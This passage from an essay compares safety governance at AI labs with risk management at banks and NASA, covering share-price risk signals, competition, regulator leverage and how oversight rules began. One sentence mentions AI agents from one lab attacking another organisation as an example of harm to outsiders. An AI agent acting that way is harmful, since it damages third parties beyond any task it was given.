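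Share prices would also be a poor substitute. Tail risk in a bank's shares mainly measures the danger to its owners. Much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on people who own no part of the lab, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A lab could therefore look safe to investors and still endanger everyone else.

Competition also differs. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but not because another organisation might launch the same shuttle first. Banks are closer to labs in this respect. While prices were rising before the crisis, a risk officer who blocked a profitable trade could see a rival bank make money from it.

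But banks also had outside regulators who could inspect their books and impose requirements, so a risk officer who lost an argument could warn that examiners would ask about it. A head of safety at an AI lab has less leverage of this kind because, although California and the EU have rules for frontier developers, no outside body routinely approves models before release. The benefits that Ellul and Yerramilli found may partly depend on regulatory pressure, in which case a lab that copied a bank's internal structure would benefit less than the banks did.

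This difference need not be permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became legally binding only later. They examined fifty older mechanisms for checking power and found that almost all of them started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.
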